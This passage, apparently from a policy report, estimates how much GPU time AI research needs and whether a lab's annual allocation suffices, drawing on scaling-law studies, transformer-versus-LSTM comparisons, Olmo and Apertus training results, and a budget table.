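These estimates of the computing the inventors used are low, as Barnett acknowledges, because papers rarely include failed attempts. If failures and preliminary work added 50%, as they did for *LinMix*, the total would be about 2.2 million hours. The study also leaves out methods that companies have kept secret, and everything after pretraining.

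Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing power, the amount has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. One typical innovation would then use half the lab's annual hours. A year later, at the same growth rate, it would need more than the lab's whole allocation.

That projection probably overstates how much computing power a new idea requires. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 60,000 GPU hours each, but six of those seven came from companies, which had plenty of GPUs and little reason to limit their use. A lab with a fixed allocation would stop unpromising runs earlier and use smaller models.

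A more serious limitation is that Barnett counted the first demonstration and not the later tests at scale. The original transformer experiments, which were mainly about translation, would take about 40 hours on a GH200. They did not show that the same design would work in models thousands of times larger. Other teams showed that it did later, using far more computing power.

### Small tests can mislead

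In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data, and recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow equally. Later researchers traced much of the error in the first study to its small models and its method of counting parameters.

Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule gave similar results over the range that Kaplan tested, so the error did not show there. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at the computing levels of 2023, a developer following Kaplan's rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computing for the same result. The field had drawn the wrong rule from small experiments, but the study that corrected it would use only about 5% of the lab's hours for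 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested directly whether the value of a new method depends on scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, then measured how much computing each type needed to reach the same accuracy.

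The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing levels. At 2023 levels, even an early form of transformer would have a 352-fold advantage.

Most other improvements did not behave this way. When the team removed several refinements made to transformers since 2017, the loss of efficiency was about the same at every size tested. Most individual refinements saved less than half the computing, and their effects overlapped. If the separate effects of all the changes tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, had multiplied, efficiency would have risen 21.7-fold, but together the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain.

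The team estimates that language models became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study estimated a total gain of 22,000 times, and much remains to be explained under either estimate.

The large factors depend on a very long extrapolation. Training the largest transformer in the experiments at a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, or six minutes on one GH200. The 2023 level in the study is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 130,000 times as much. The researchers recognise that a small error in the slope would change the result a great deal, and better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. The lab could replace much of this extrapolation with measurement, since a single run at the 2023 level would take only about 13,000 GPU hours.

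A rising advantage makes a good idea easy to miss. Suppose the gain from a method grows with the tenth root of the computing used, and the method breaks even with the standard one at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

- in a six-minute test on one GPU, the method looks about 20% less efficient than the standard one;
- in a run of 1,000 GPU hours, it is twice as efficient;
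- in a run of 1 million GPU hours, it is four times as efficient.

A team that ran only the first test would drop the idea without seeing that its advantage grows with size, so the worked budget includes scaling tests at several sizes.

#### Evidence from Apertus and Olmo

Gains can also shrink as models get larger. On the earlier Olmo data, the Apertus design matched the original 1-billion-parameter model with 46% fewer tokens, but the saving at 7 billion parameters was only 30%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the larger model had less data relative to its size and the team did not adjust the training settings to suit it.

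Models normally improve faster near the end of training, when the program starts making smaller corrections to the parameters. The smaller Apertus model did, but the full-sized one, with 70 billion parameters, showed no clear change. The team suspects that the corrections had been too small from the start, but had no time to check.

The team also tried 8-bit arithmetic late in the run. This made training about 26% faster, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply and the team had to go back to 16 bits. By the rule above, a lab would need about 100,000 GPU hours just to reach the point where the error rose.

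Ettinger and colleagues describe a simpler difficulty, which is that small models often do no better than chance on maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, so a useful change may not show in their scores. The Olmo team instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, even when the model would not have chosen it. This measure improves gradually and let the team make decisions using models of up to 1 billion parameters, though it cannot reveal failures that happen only in large models.

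The findings of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible. The transformer took little compute to invent, and its advantage grows with scale, but even in tiny models it was nearly eight times as efficient as an LSTM. The allocation is enough to discover methods like that. It would be harder to discover a method that is worse than the standard one at every size the lab can train. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such a method, but none of the changes they tested was one.

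### Where the limit matters

UKRI told applicants to avoid areas that industrial labs already emphasise. The lab can therefore succeed by showing that a neglected approach works at all, or that it works on hardware where current models do not. This is one reason the allocation can support more research than it could if the lab had to beat the companies' best models.

The same instruction makes large tests harder to obtain. Meta or DeepSeek eventually took an interest in every method in Barnett's study, and they had the machines to use it at full scale. A method in an area that companies ignore has no such company to test it at first, so the lab has to produce the large-scale evidence itself.

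The table estimates what different kinds of research would need.

| Research | GPU hours | How many fit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Theory with small experiments, or fine-tuning methods | 200 to 1,000 per project | thousands |
| New learning methods on models of up to 4 billion parameters | about 50,000 per project | 40 |
| Long reinforcement learning runs on existing large models | 110,000 to 140,000 per run | 14 to 18 |
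| A new architecture with 7 billion parameters | about 250,000 per run | 8 |
| A new architecture with 32 billion parameters | at least 1.06 million per run | 1 |
| A new architecture to rival the leading models | hundreds of millions per run | none |

The allocation is large enough for the first two kinds of research. Theorists mainly need time to think. Researchers who study how models learn often don't need to train any themselves, because the Olmo and Apertus teams released copies of their models from many stages of training. A lab testing an alternative to backpropagation could run dozens of studies on small models before running short of GPU hours.

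Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, needs an intermediate amount of computing power. The last round for Olmo 3.1, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter model, took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives 140,000 GPU hours for a similar stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron. The lab could have enough computing time for several such runs, but Ettinger and colleagues found that theory is little help in choosing the settings, so a team may need many attempts to get one good result.

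The lab can test a new architecture designed for home computers, with perhaps 7 billion parameters, at its full intended size. It could complete several such runs a year, which suits SOFAIR's aims well. If an architecture is meant to replace the transformer in the largest commercial models, the lab could test it at up to 32 billion parameters about once a year, with little room for a failed attempt. A company would then have to decide whether the results justified a run hundreds of times larger.
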